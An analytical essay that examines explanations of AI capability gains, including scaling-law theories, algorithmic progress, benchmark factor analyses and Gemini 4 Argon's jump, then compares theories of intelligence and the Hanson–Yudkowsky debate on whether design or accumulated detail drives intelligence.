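*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently used skills first. If some skills are common and very many others are increasingly rare, the total error can fall smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

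For example, suppose that each prediction requires one skill. Half of all predictions require the most common skill, a sixth require the next, a twelfth require the one after that, and a fraction 1/(k × (k + 1)) require the kth most common. A model that has learned the first 9 skills will fail on a tenth of predictions, and one that has learned the first 99 will fail on a hundredth. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model must be 11 times as large to cut its error from a tenth to a hundredth.

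The text a model needs grows faster than the number of skills it learns. The 9th skill comes up once in 90 predictions and the 99th once in 9,900. If a model has to encounter each skill the same number of times to learn it, learning 99 skills takes 110 times as much text as learning 9.

This theory makes predictions that the curve alone does not. Individual abilities should appear suddenly, and common ones before rare ones. The two exponents in the scaling law should also be related. If the loss falls with size as N^(−α), it should fall with data as D^(−α/(1+α)). An α of 0.34 then implies a β of 0.25, which is fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann's team measured. But the reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues puts β at 0.37 and α at 0.35, for which the theory predicts a β of only 0.26. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory predicts the exponent for size accurately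 but usually underestimates the one for the length of training.

There is some direct evidence for the skills. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on artificial datasets. They then grouped a language model's predictions by how each one would change the model in training, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed the pattern their theory requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured the loss separately for each type of example and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

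The weak point is how researchers identify a skill. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that they can find the quanta only after training a model, and that many of the groups do not correspond to any recognisable skill. Saying that a model has learned more quanta then comes close to restating that it makes fewer errors. The explanation would be much stronger if researchers could list the skills before training and estimate their frequencies from the text.

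The theory also treats skills as independent, although some clearly build on others. A model can hardly learn to add fractions before it can add whole numbers, however many fractions appear in its training text. Copies of language models saved at different stages of training show that they learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. It predicts equal exponents for size and training, which fits published results better, though its predictions also don't match observations for some distributions of skills.

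An experimenter could test these accounts by making one skill twice as common in the training text. If frequency determines the order in which a model learns skills, it should learn that skill earlier. If the skill depends on another, the extra examples should make little difference until the model has learned the other skill.

### Features that share dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the same curve by how a model stores information. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the list's length is called the model's dimension, or width. Gopher has a width of 16,384 and Chinchilla 8,192. If each feature of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a chemical, took up one number, Chinchilla could represent only 8,192 features.

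A language model can represent many more features than its internal vector has numbers, because each feature is a pattern across all of the numbers. This is called superposition. The patterns overlap, so when one feature is present, others also appear faintly present, and this interference causes errors. For patterns chosen at random, the average squared overlap is 1 divided by the vector's width, so doubling the width halves the interference.

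If this interference causes most of the loss that depends on size, that loss should be inversely proportional to width. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width. When developers add layers in proportion to width, N grows roughly as the cube of the width, so this part of the loss should fall as N^(−1/3). That exponent, 0.33, is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann's team measured. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and losses that matched their predictions.

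The scaling law counts every parameter equally, but in this theory interference depends on the model's width. The theory implies that a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one can have different amounts of interference even if they are the same size.

Liu and colleagues also disagree with Michaud and colleagues about how frequencies affect the exponent. On Michaud and colleagues' account, the exponent depends on how quickly skills become rarer down the list. Liu and colleagues agree that something like this happens when superposition is weak and the model represents only the most common features cleanly. But they predict that when superposition is strong, the exponent will be nearly the same for a wide range of frequencies. Training models on artificial texts with very different frequencies would therefore be a good test. The four model families are a less decisive test, because developers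 train most language models on similar kinds of text.

Both theories could be partly right, since one is about what a model learns and the other is about how the model stores what it learns. Superposition cannot explain why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla had half of Gopher's width and the same number of layers, so it should have had more interference. It did better because the extra training text reduced the rest of its error by more than the extra interference added.

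### Methods that help mainly large models

Models also improve because researchers find better training methods. They usually measure the gain from a new method by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one to reach the same loss, the gain is tenfold.

An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much each had contributed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other published work that the remaining ones added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

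Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which helps large models much more than small ones. Until about 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Transformers can look back directly at any earlier token. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs with increasing amounts of computation, the transformer's loss fell faster.

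Suppose, for illustration, that an old method's error is C^(−0.10) and a new method's is C^(−0.12), where C is the amount of computation.

| Computation with the new method | Computation the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 10-fold |
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 100-fold |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who tested the new method only at the smallest scale would measure a tenfold improvement and miss most of its value. Gundlach and colleagues allowed for effects like this and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The figure depends partly on extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as the largest transformers.

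This contradicts an earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted scaling laws to models published over the years and concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed almost nothing to progress. The results probably differ because newer models tend to use both better methods and more computation, so a statistical fit can easily attribute a gain to the passage of time when it came from using a new method at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the design and the scale separately, so their evidence on the exponents is better.

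If they are right, better methods have raised efficiency tens of thousands of times for developers of the largest models but much less for developers of small ones, so no single figure describes the progress. How much of the gap between an old model and a new one is credited to method and how much to computation also depends on a convention, as it did with the invented programs' memory and speed. If computation stopped growing, progress in methods would probably slow too, because researchers could not use the gains that appear only at larger scales and could not easily discover them.

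### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Developers rarely publish ablations of their largest models, so other researchers often have only benchmark scores to work with. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of about 100 public models with a method closely related to the factor analysis of human test scores. One component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, as people do on mental tests.

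With models, researchers often know one cause of a difference in ability, because developers tend to release models in families trained by the same method at several sizes. Within each family, Ruan and colleagues found that the components rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Some families gained more ability than others from the same amount of computation. The researchers used this pattern to predict how strong models would perform on complicated tasks from the scores of weaker ones.

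Computation explains the gap between two models well if they belong to the same family. Between families, the analysis attributes the rest of the gap to "efficiency", which is only a name for whatever the better family's developers did differently. They may have used cleaner text, a better design or training problems that resemble the benchmarks, and the scores alone can't show which.

Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to work out which abilities cause others from the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. Many of these models were modified versions of the same few base models. Versions of a strong base model will do well at both mathematics and following instructions, even if neither ability helps the other, so they controlled for the base model before looking for causal connections.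 They found three underlying factors in a causal chain, from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematical reasoning.

This causal chain predicts the result of an intervention, which a list of correlations does not. If the chain is right, training a model to follow instructions should improve its mathematics, but training it in mathematics should not improve how well it follows instructions. However, the analysis assumes that the factors affect one another linearly and that the base model is their only important shared cause. A developer who adds both mathematics problems and instructions to the training set would create another shared cause. The chain is best treated as a hypothesis until someone trains models on each skill separately and measures the effect on the others.

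An ablation gives more reliable evidence than either method, but only for the scale tested. Benchmark scores also cover the largest models, but they leave much more doubt about the cause.

### Why Gemini 4 Argon beat its trend

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, was a large improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash series. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the new model 53 points on an index of benchmarks and the older one 30.

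Google DeepMind tracks its models' progress with its own index, based on 92 tests. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that Argon scored above the trend on this index too. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to more computation and organisational investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of the company's research by AI. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are too noisy to distinguish no acceleration from a fairly large one.

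Others at the company have instead emphasised AI's role in developing new models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that when Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, it said AI agents working in long loops had "further accelerated" the model's development. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, credited the recent leap in its models to AI systems that help to build their successors.

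These statements may be answers to different questions. The safety report deals with why Argon did better than the trend predicted, while Kavukcuoglu was discussing the recent progress of several models. If AI agents had been helping at a steady rate for a year, their work would already be part of the trend. That work could then help explain why Argon beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not why it beat the trend. The two attributions could also conflict.

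Google could test whether computation was responsible by training one model by its previous method with Argon's computation, and another by Argon's method with the previous amount. If the first model did nearly as well as Argon, computation would explain most of the gap. To test how much AI agents contributed, Google would need to train another model without the improvements the agents found. "Organisational investment" is too vague to test this way. Hiring more researchers changes a model's score only if they change its data, design or training, and those changes would be the better explanation.

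Full-sized versions of these experiments would be extremely expensive. A cheaper method would be to train a series of small models by the old method, fit a scaling law to them, and predict how a model with Argon's computation should score. If Argon only matched this prediction, computation would be enough to explain its score, without a better method. If it did much better, computation would not be enough. This comparison could still mislead if the old and new methods differ mainly at large scale, as LSTMs and transformers do.

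The comparison would also have to control for how much the models write. Google raised the maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million for Argon, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Artificial Analysis found that Argon averaged 62,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score with 27,000. Some of Argon's gain over earlier models may therefore come from longer reasoning during the task. Anyone with access to the models can check this by giving them the same token limit.

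Outsiders can't check most of the rest without knowing how much computation went into each model, what data it was trained on and which experiments failed. Companies keep these details secret from competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's documents in *Gemini 4 Argon* and found only a general description of the training, with the usual kinds of data and methods.

Even privileged access to a developer's evidence does not fully settle what caused its progress. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible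 for most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot check the attribution. METR's researchers saw that evidence but still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

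## General theories of intelligence and what they predict

A general theory of intelligence should predict, from a full description of two systems and their environments, which will be more intelligent and why. Developers usually work in the opposite order, testing two models first and then looking for the reason they differ.

Many definitions of intelligence don't try to explain why one mind is more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, ranks agents by the rewards they collect, regardless of how they work internally. In *What is an intelligent system?*, Molina (2026) considers definitions based on achieving goals practical because engineers can apply them to observed behaviour without dealing with poorly understood aspects of the mind. But because such definitions leave out those aspects, they can't explain the behaviour. Three other theories take account of what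 a system knows, how it learned, or what machine it runs on.

### Using what one knows

Newell defines intelligence as how fully a system uses the knowledge it has. In 1982 he described an ideal agent whose only rule is to choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. An agent that always does this is perfectly intelligent by his definition, however little it knows, so failing for lack of knowledge doesn't count against its intelligence.

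Suppose two doctors see the same 100 patients. Hall has learned enough to diagnose 50 of them and gets 48 right. Reid has learned enough to diagnose 90 and gets 60 right. Reid diagnoses more patients correctly, but Hall is more intelligent on Newell's definition because she uses 96 per cent of her relevant knowledge and Reid uses 67 per cent.

The definition therefore separates knowing more from using knowledge better as possible causes of a gap. In John Duncan's experiments, some people with "goal neglect" could repeat an instruction they had just failed to follow, so the experimenters could confirm that they knew the instruction without relying on the failed task.

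It is usually hard to find out what a system knows. A researcher who infers its knowledge only from its actions will always conclude that it uses everything it knows. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the best move in every position, so if knowing the rules includes knowing everything that follows from them, a beginner and a grandmaster both know the best move. The researcher has to decide how much reasoning a player can need and still count as knowing the answer.

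Newell's definition also doesn't explain why one system uses more of its knowledge than another. For that he needed a separate theory of the machinery, which he and his colleagues built into a program called Soar. When Soar's rules don't determine its next step, it searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule, so it needn't search the next time. This explains one such difference, because a copy of Soar that couldn't store new rules would have to repeat every search.

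### Learning from little

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. He thought that skill alone was a poor measure, because a developer can produce it by building in the answers or by providing unlimited practice. In simplified form, his measure is:

> intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience), averaged over many tasks

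- **Difficulty of generalising** is how far the test goes beyond what the system met in practice. A system that only repeats stored answers gets no credit.
- **Prior knowledge** is how much of the solution the system had before it started.
- **Experience** is how much relevant information it received while learning.

For example, three hypothetical people learn a card game and end up equally good at it. The difficulty of generalising is 1 for all of them.

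| Learner | Skill reached | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| Leo | 90 | 10 | 80 | 1 |
| Mia | 90 | 70 | 20 | 1 |

Nora and Leo would do equally well in a tournament, but Nora needed only a quarter as much experience and scores three times as high on this measure. Mia learned from as little practice as Nora, but she had already played a similar game, so her score is no higher than Leo's.

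On this measure, people do much better than language models at any skill they share, at least if we ignore what people inherit. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, less than a hundredth of the text that Chinchilla learned from. But evolution gave that reader a brain prepared for learning, and nobody knows how to express that inheritance in the same units as the text.

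Chollet's measure doesn't explain why Nora learned from less. She might have a better memory, or she might have noticed a pattern that Leo missed. The measure still helps researchers look for the cause, because it gives them a reason to compare learners with the same prior knowledge and practice. Studies that compare children with chimpanzees often fail to do this, because the children have experience that the chimpanzees lack.

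Chollet also designed a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Bakshi (2026) writes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5 per cent in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computation. On a harder version released in 2025, similar models scored from single figures to about 20 per cent. Bakshi concludes that the computation had raised the score without making the models more efficient learners.

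The drop is weak evidence for this, because a harder test lowers almost everyone's score. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025. Chollet's formula counts experience but not computation, so a system that spends a very long time processing three examples can still be efficient on his measure. If computation matters too, we need a theory that also accounts for the machine doing it.

### The best program for the machine

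A system is boundedly optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out this idea in 1995. It can be written as:

> l* = the program l, among all those that M can run, for which V(l, M, E) is highest

- **M** is the machine, with its particular speed and memory.
- **E** is the environment, including any deadlines.
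- **V** is how well the machine does in that environment when it runs program l.
- **l\*** is the best program for that machine.

Suppose a computer has to choose a route for an ambulance. One program takes three minutes to find the best route, a 10-minute drive. Another takes a second to find an 11-minute route. The quick program is better, because the ambulance arrives after about 11 minutes instead of 13. On a computer 100 times as fast, the thorough program needs less than two seconds, so it is better. The faster hardware changes which program is best, as well as how quickly each one runs.

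Similarly, in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, looking for rules benefited only learners with enough memory. Bounded optimality can thus explain why a difference in the amount of memory might lead two species to solve a problem by different methods.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the idea to people and call it resource rationality. They assume that a person makes roughly the best use of limited time and memory. This could explain why people's estimates stay too close to the first number they think of. Each adjustment takes effort, and at some point a slightly better estimate is not worth the extra effort. This explanation predicts that people will adjust further when errors have worse consequences.

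Bounded optimality comes closest to what a general theory should provide, because the machine and the environment together determine the best possible performance. It can also separate the contribution of the machine from that of the program. Suppose system A scores 60 on a machine whose best program would score 80, and system B scores 50 on a machine whose best program would score 55. If both ran their best programs, A would lead by 25 points. But A's current program falls 20 points short of the best one for its machine, while B's falls 5 points short, so A leads by 10.

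In practice, nobody can find the best program for anything as complicated as a brain, because there are too many to search. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs that are just 1,000 bits long. Researchers therefore have to guess both a mind's limits and the best way to work within them. If they adjust the assumed limits until the observed behaviour looks optimal, the limits don't explain the behaviour, because they were chosen to fit it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the limits on one task and using them to predict behaviour on another.

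### Equal intelligence from different mechanisms

Barack and Jaegle deny that intelligence could be any particular mechanism. A mechanism consists of certain parts organised in a certain way, so systems with different parts or organisation have different mechanisms. Yet a person, an animal with a very different brain and an artificial neural network may all be equally intelligent at some task.

Barack and Jaegle argue that equally intelligent systems might differ even under a looser description of the mechanism, one that leaves out details such as whether it is made of neurons or chips. They also think the description would have to include things outside the system, because in their view intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its tools, language and companions. They compare this to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb although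 none of its parts can do so alone.

This is a good objection to defining intelligence as a mechanism, but an explanation of one gap need not explain every gap. Suppose two of these circuits differ only in their batteries, and the one with the higher voltage lights its bulb more brightly. The ability to light a bulb belongs to the whole circuit, but the battery explains the difference in brightness. In another pair, the difference might be due to a corroded wire. Similarly, Chinchilla beat Gopher mainly because it learned from more text, and Qwen learned more than Llama from the same training because it already checked its work. Neither explanation has to account for the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

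Context can also be the difference that matters, as when only one of two equally able people has a pencil and paper.

The objection rules out a theory that ranks every mind by how much it has of one mechanism, but not bounded optimality, since two completely different programs can be equally good on the same machine.

### Requirements instead of a mechanism

Bakshi, a lawyer, lists 23 properties that any general intelligence might need, rather than looking for a single mechanism. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Others include reasoning about causes, learning from a culture, and dealing with agents who have private information and different interests. Bakshi draws these properties from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none of them reduces to another.

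The argument borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out in 1974 that the things one science studies may take many forms in a more basic science. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or computer records, so a physical description of coins could not replace economics. Bakshi infers that progress on one requirement will not by itself bring progress on the others, and therefore that no single advance in design can produce general intelligence.

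This doesn't follow, because one cause can improve several things that don't reduce to one another. Literacy helps people trade and run courts, although trade and law are not kinds of literacy. Only experiments can show whether one advance can meet several of Bakshi's requirements.

One of Bakshi's testable predictions is that progress in symbol grounding will not transfer to causal reasoning. The prediction fails if scores for the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within a year. This is risky because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But a high correlation would not show transfer, because more computation can improve both abilities at once. A better test would be to train a model on one ability alone and see whether the other improves.

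The list can rank two systems if one meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. It cannot rank two ordinary adults, who presumably meet them all. Bakshi also acknowledges that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so some of the 23 requirements may be human peculiarities that another kind of mind would not need.

### Better design in humans and apes

Even if no single mechanism defines intelligence, most large differences in intelligence might have the same kind of cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the most important cause is better design, while Robin Hanson thinks it is the accumulation of many useful details. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued about this in blog posts from 2008, and Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later collected the exchange in a book. Both sides treat the difference between humans and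 other apes as important evidence.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so he thinks our ancestors would have become human much sooner if a larger brain had been enough. He concludes that most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, its procedures for processing information.

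The conclusion is plausible but not certain, because other obstacles could have kept brains small. A large brain needs a lot of food, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

His second argument is about energy. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's supply. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and further thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same amount of thinking with less energy. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total.

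The growth shows that the benefits of a bigger brain came to outweigh its drawbacks. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could a growing stock of cultural knowledge, as in the models that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that improvements became harder to find. By his dates, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that it is hard to quantify how much intelligence improved in each period, and that natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains in the second.

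Yudkowsky replies that natural selection can't make much use of very small advantages. A mutation that increases its carriers' reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of half a million, spreading takes about 875 generations. If each improvement had brought almost no benefit, hardly any would have spread. But a benefit in reproduction may not reflect an equal gain in intelligence. He acknowledges that if people competed for the cleverest partner, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest could have had many more children.

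If Yudkowsky is right, a better-designed mind could surpass humans at many tasks without a huge increase in hardware.

### Details and culture

Hanson thinks that brains resemble cities and economies, in which the overall plan matters less than "a mass of capable detail". He gives his reasons in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces. Human brains seem to differ only modestly from those of other primates, and the difference at first let humans innovate faster without directly improving their performance. Humans then beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. In AI, overall design had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of research, and progress in algorithms seemed to depend on better hardware.

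In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that a human without culture would not be much better than a chimpanzee. Learning from others mainly requires watching them closely, matching their movements to one's own and controlling one's hands precisely, though making distinct sounds also helps. Humans may have needed only modest improvements in each of these abilities to pass a threshold beyond which culture could accumulate.

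Suppose each generation of a group invents one skill and passes on a fixed share, r, of the skills it has. The number of skills settles at 1/(1 − r), which is 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99. A small improvement in copying can therefore give a group ten times as many skills without anyone becoming more inventive.

Yudkowsky accepts that culture complicates the comparison. The more credit we give to writing and large populations for the Moon landing, the less we can give to individual brains. But he thinks that even if chimpanzees could copy skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that the gain from culture can happen only once. The printing press seems to have brought another large gain long after the invention of writing, and minds that could copy skills directly might gain even more.

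The experiments on apes give each side some support. The two-year-olds in the 2007 comparison did no better overall than chimpanzees on physical problems, which fits Hanson's view that the main human advantage is learning from others. But apes raised by humans have not acquired anything like human language, so they must lack something that culture alone cannot supply. That could be a better algorithm or several modest improvements of the kind Hanson describes.

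Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that human and chimpanzee brains look much alike. Hanson concludes that they share the same architecture. Yudkowsky would expect the resemblance after only a few hundred thousand generations, because evolution builds complicated new organs slowly. A mutation that helps only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. Many small changes to the brain's algorithms could have accumulated in that time without altering its overall shape. Part of the disagreement arises because Hanson's evidence is about the brain's general plan, while Yudkowsky's claim is about the algorithms it runs.

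### Evidence from later AI

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cites DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself, without human games or expert advice. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then, with a simpler design than earlier versions. Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson, because AlphaGo had improved without the centuries of accumulated human knowledge that earlier versions had drawn on.

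AlphaGo Zero shows that a good learning method can replace human knowledge of Go. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could produce as much accurate experience as it needed. It learned in far fewer days than a person would need, but it played millions of games in those three days, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. On Chollet's measure, it may therefore not have been an efficient learner. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson mentioned an analysis that found progress in Go was unusually fast for the time it took but normal for the computation it used.

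Language models fit Yudkowsky's view less well because they depend on an enormous amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which checks both men's predictions, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than computation, and had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. He had also doubted that developers could easily transfer improvements between AI systems, but most developers adopted the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text.

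The guess about desktop computers is a claim about the best program such a machine could run. Large models show that the methods people have found so far need much more computation, but this doesn't refute the guess.

Hanson was wrong about how AI systems would get their knowledge. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff wrote millions of facts into a database by hand, and expected serious AI projects to import those facts. Language models instead learned far more from ordinary text, without using Cyc. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. He believed that intelligence requires many specialised tools. A large model may well contain many such tools, but a fairly simple training method produced them all at once, so nobody had to build each one.

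In *Foom Update*, Hanson accepts that large models suggest architecture substantially affects performance, though not obviously more than it did in earlier AI. He also notes that the best systems are not much better than the second and third best, which fits his view that improvements spread among developers. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are a more recent example, with equal scores on Artificial Analysis' index.

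Progress in AI therefore suggests that both design and detail matter. Larger models of the same design, trained on more text, improve at a wide range of tasks, so a broad advantage doesn't require a new design. But the switch from LSTMs to transformers was a change of design, and it helped more as models grew, much as Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms made larger brains worthwhile.

Neither result shows which kind of change made humans different from chimpanzees. Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him. Such differences might be hard to see, just as someone who compared a trained LSTM and a trained transformer only by their number of parameters would miss what makes one better. To support Yudkowsky's view, neuroscientists would need to find a difference in how human and chimpanzee neurons connect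 or learn, and then show that it gives a large advantage even when brain size and upbringing are the same.
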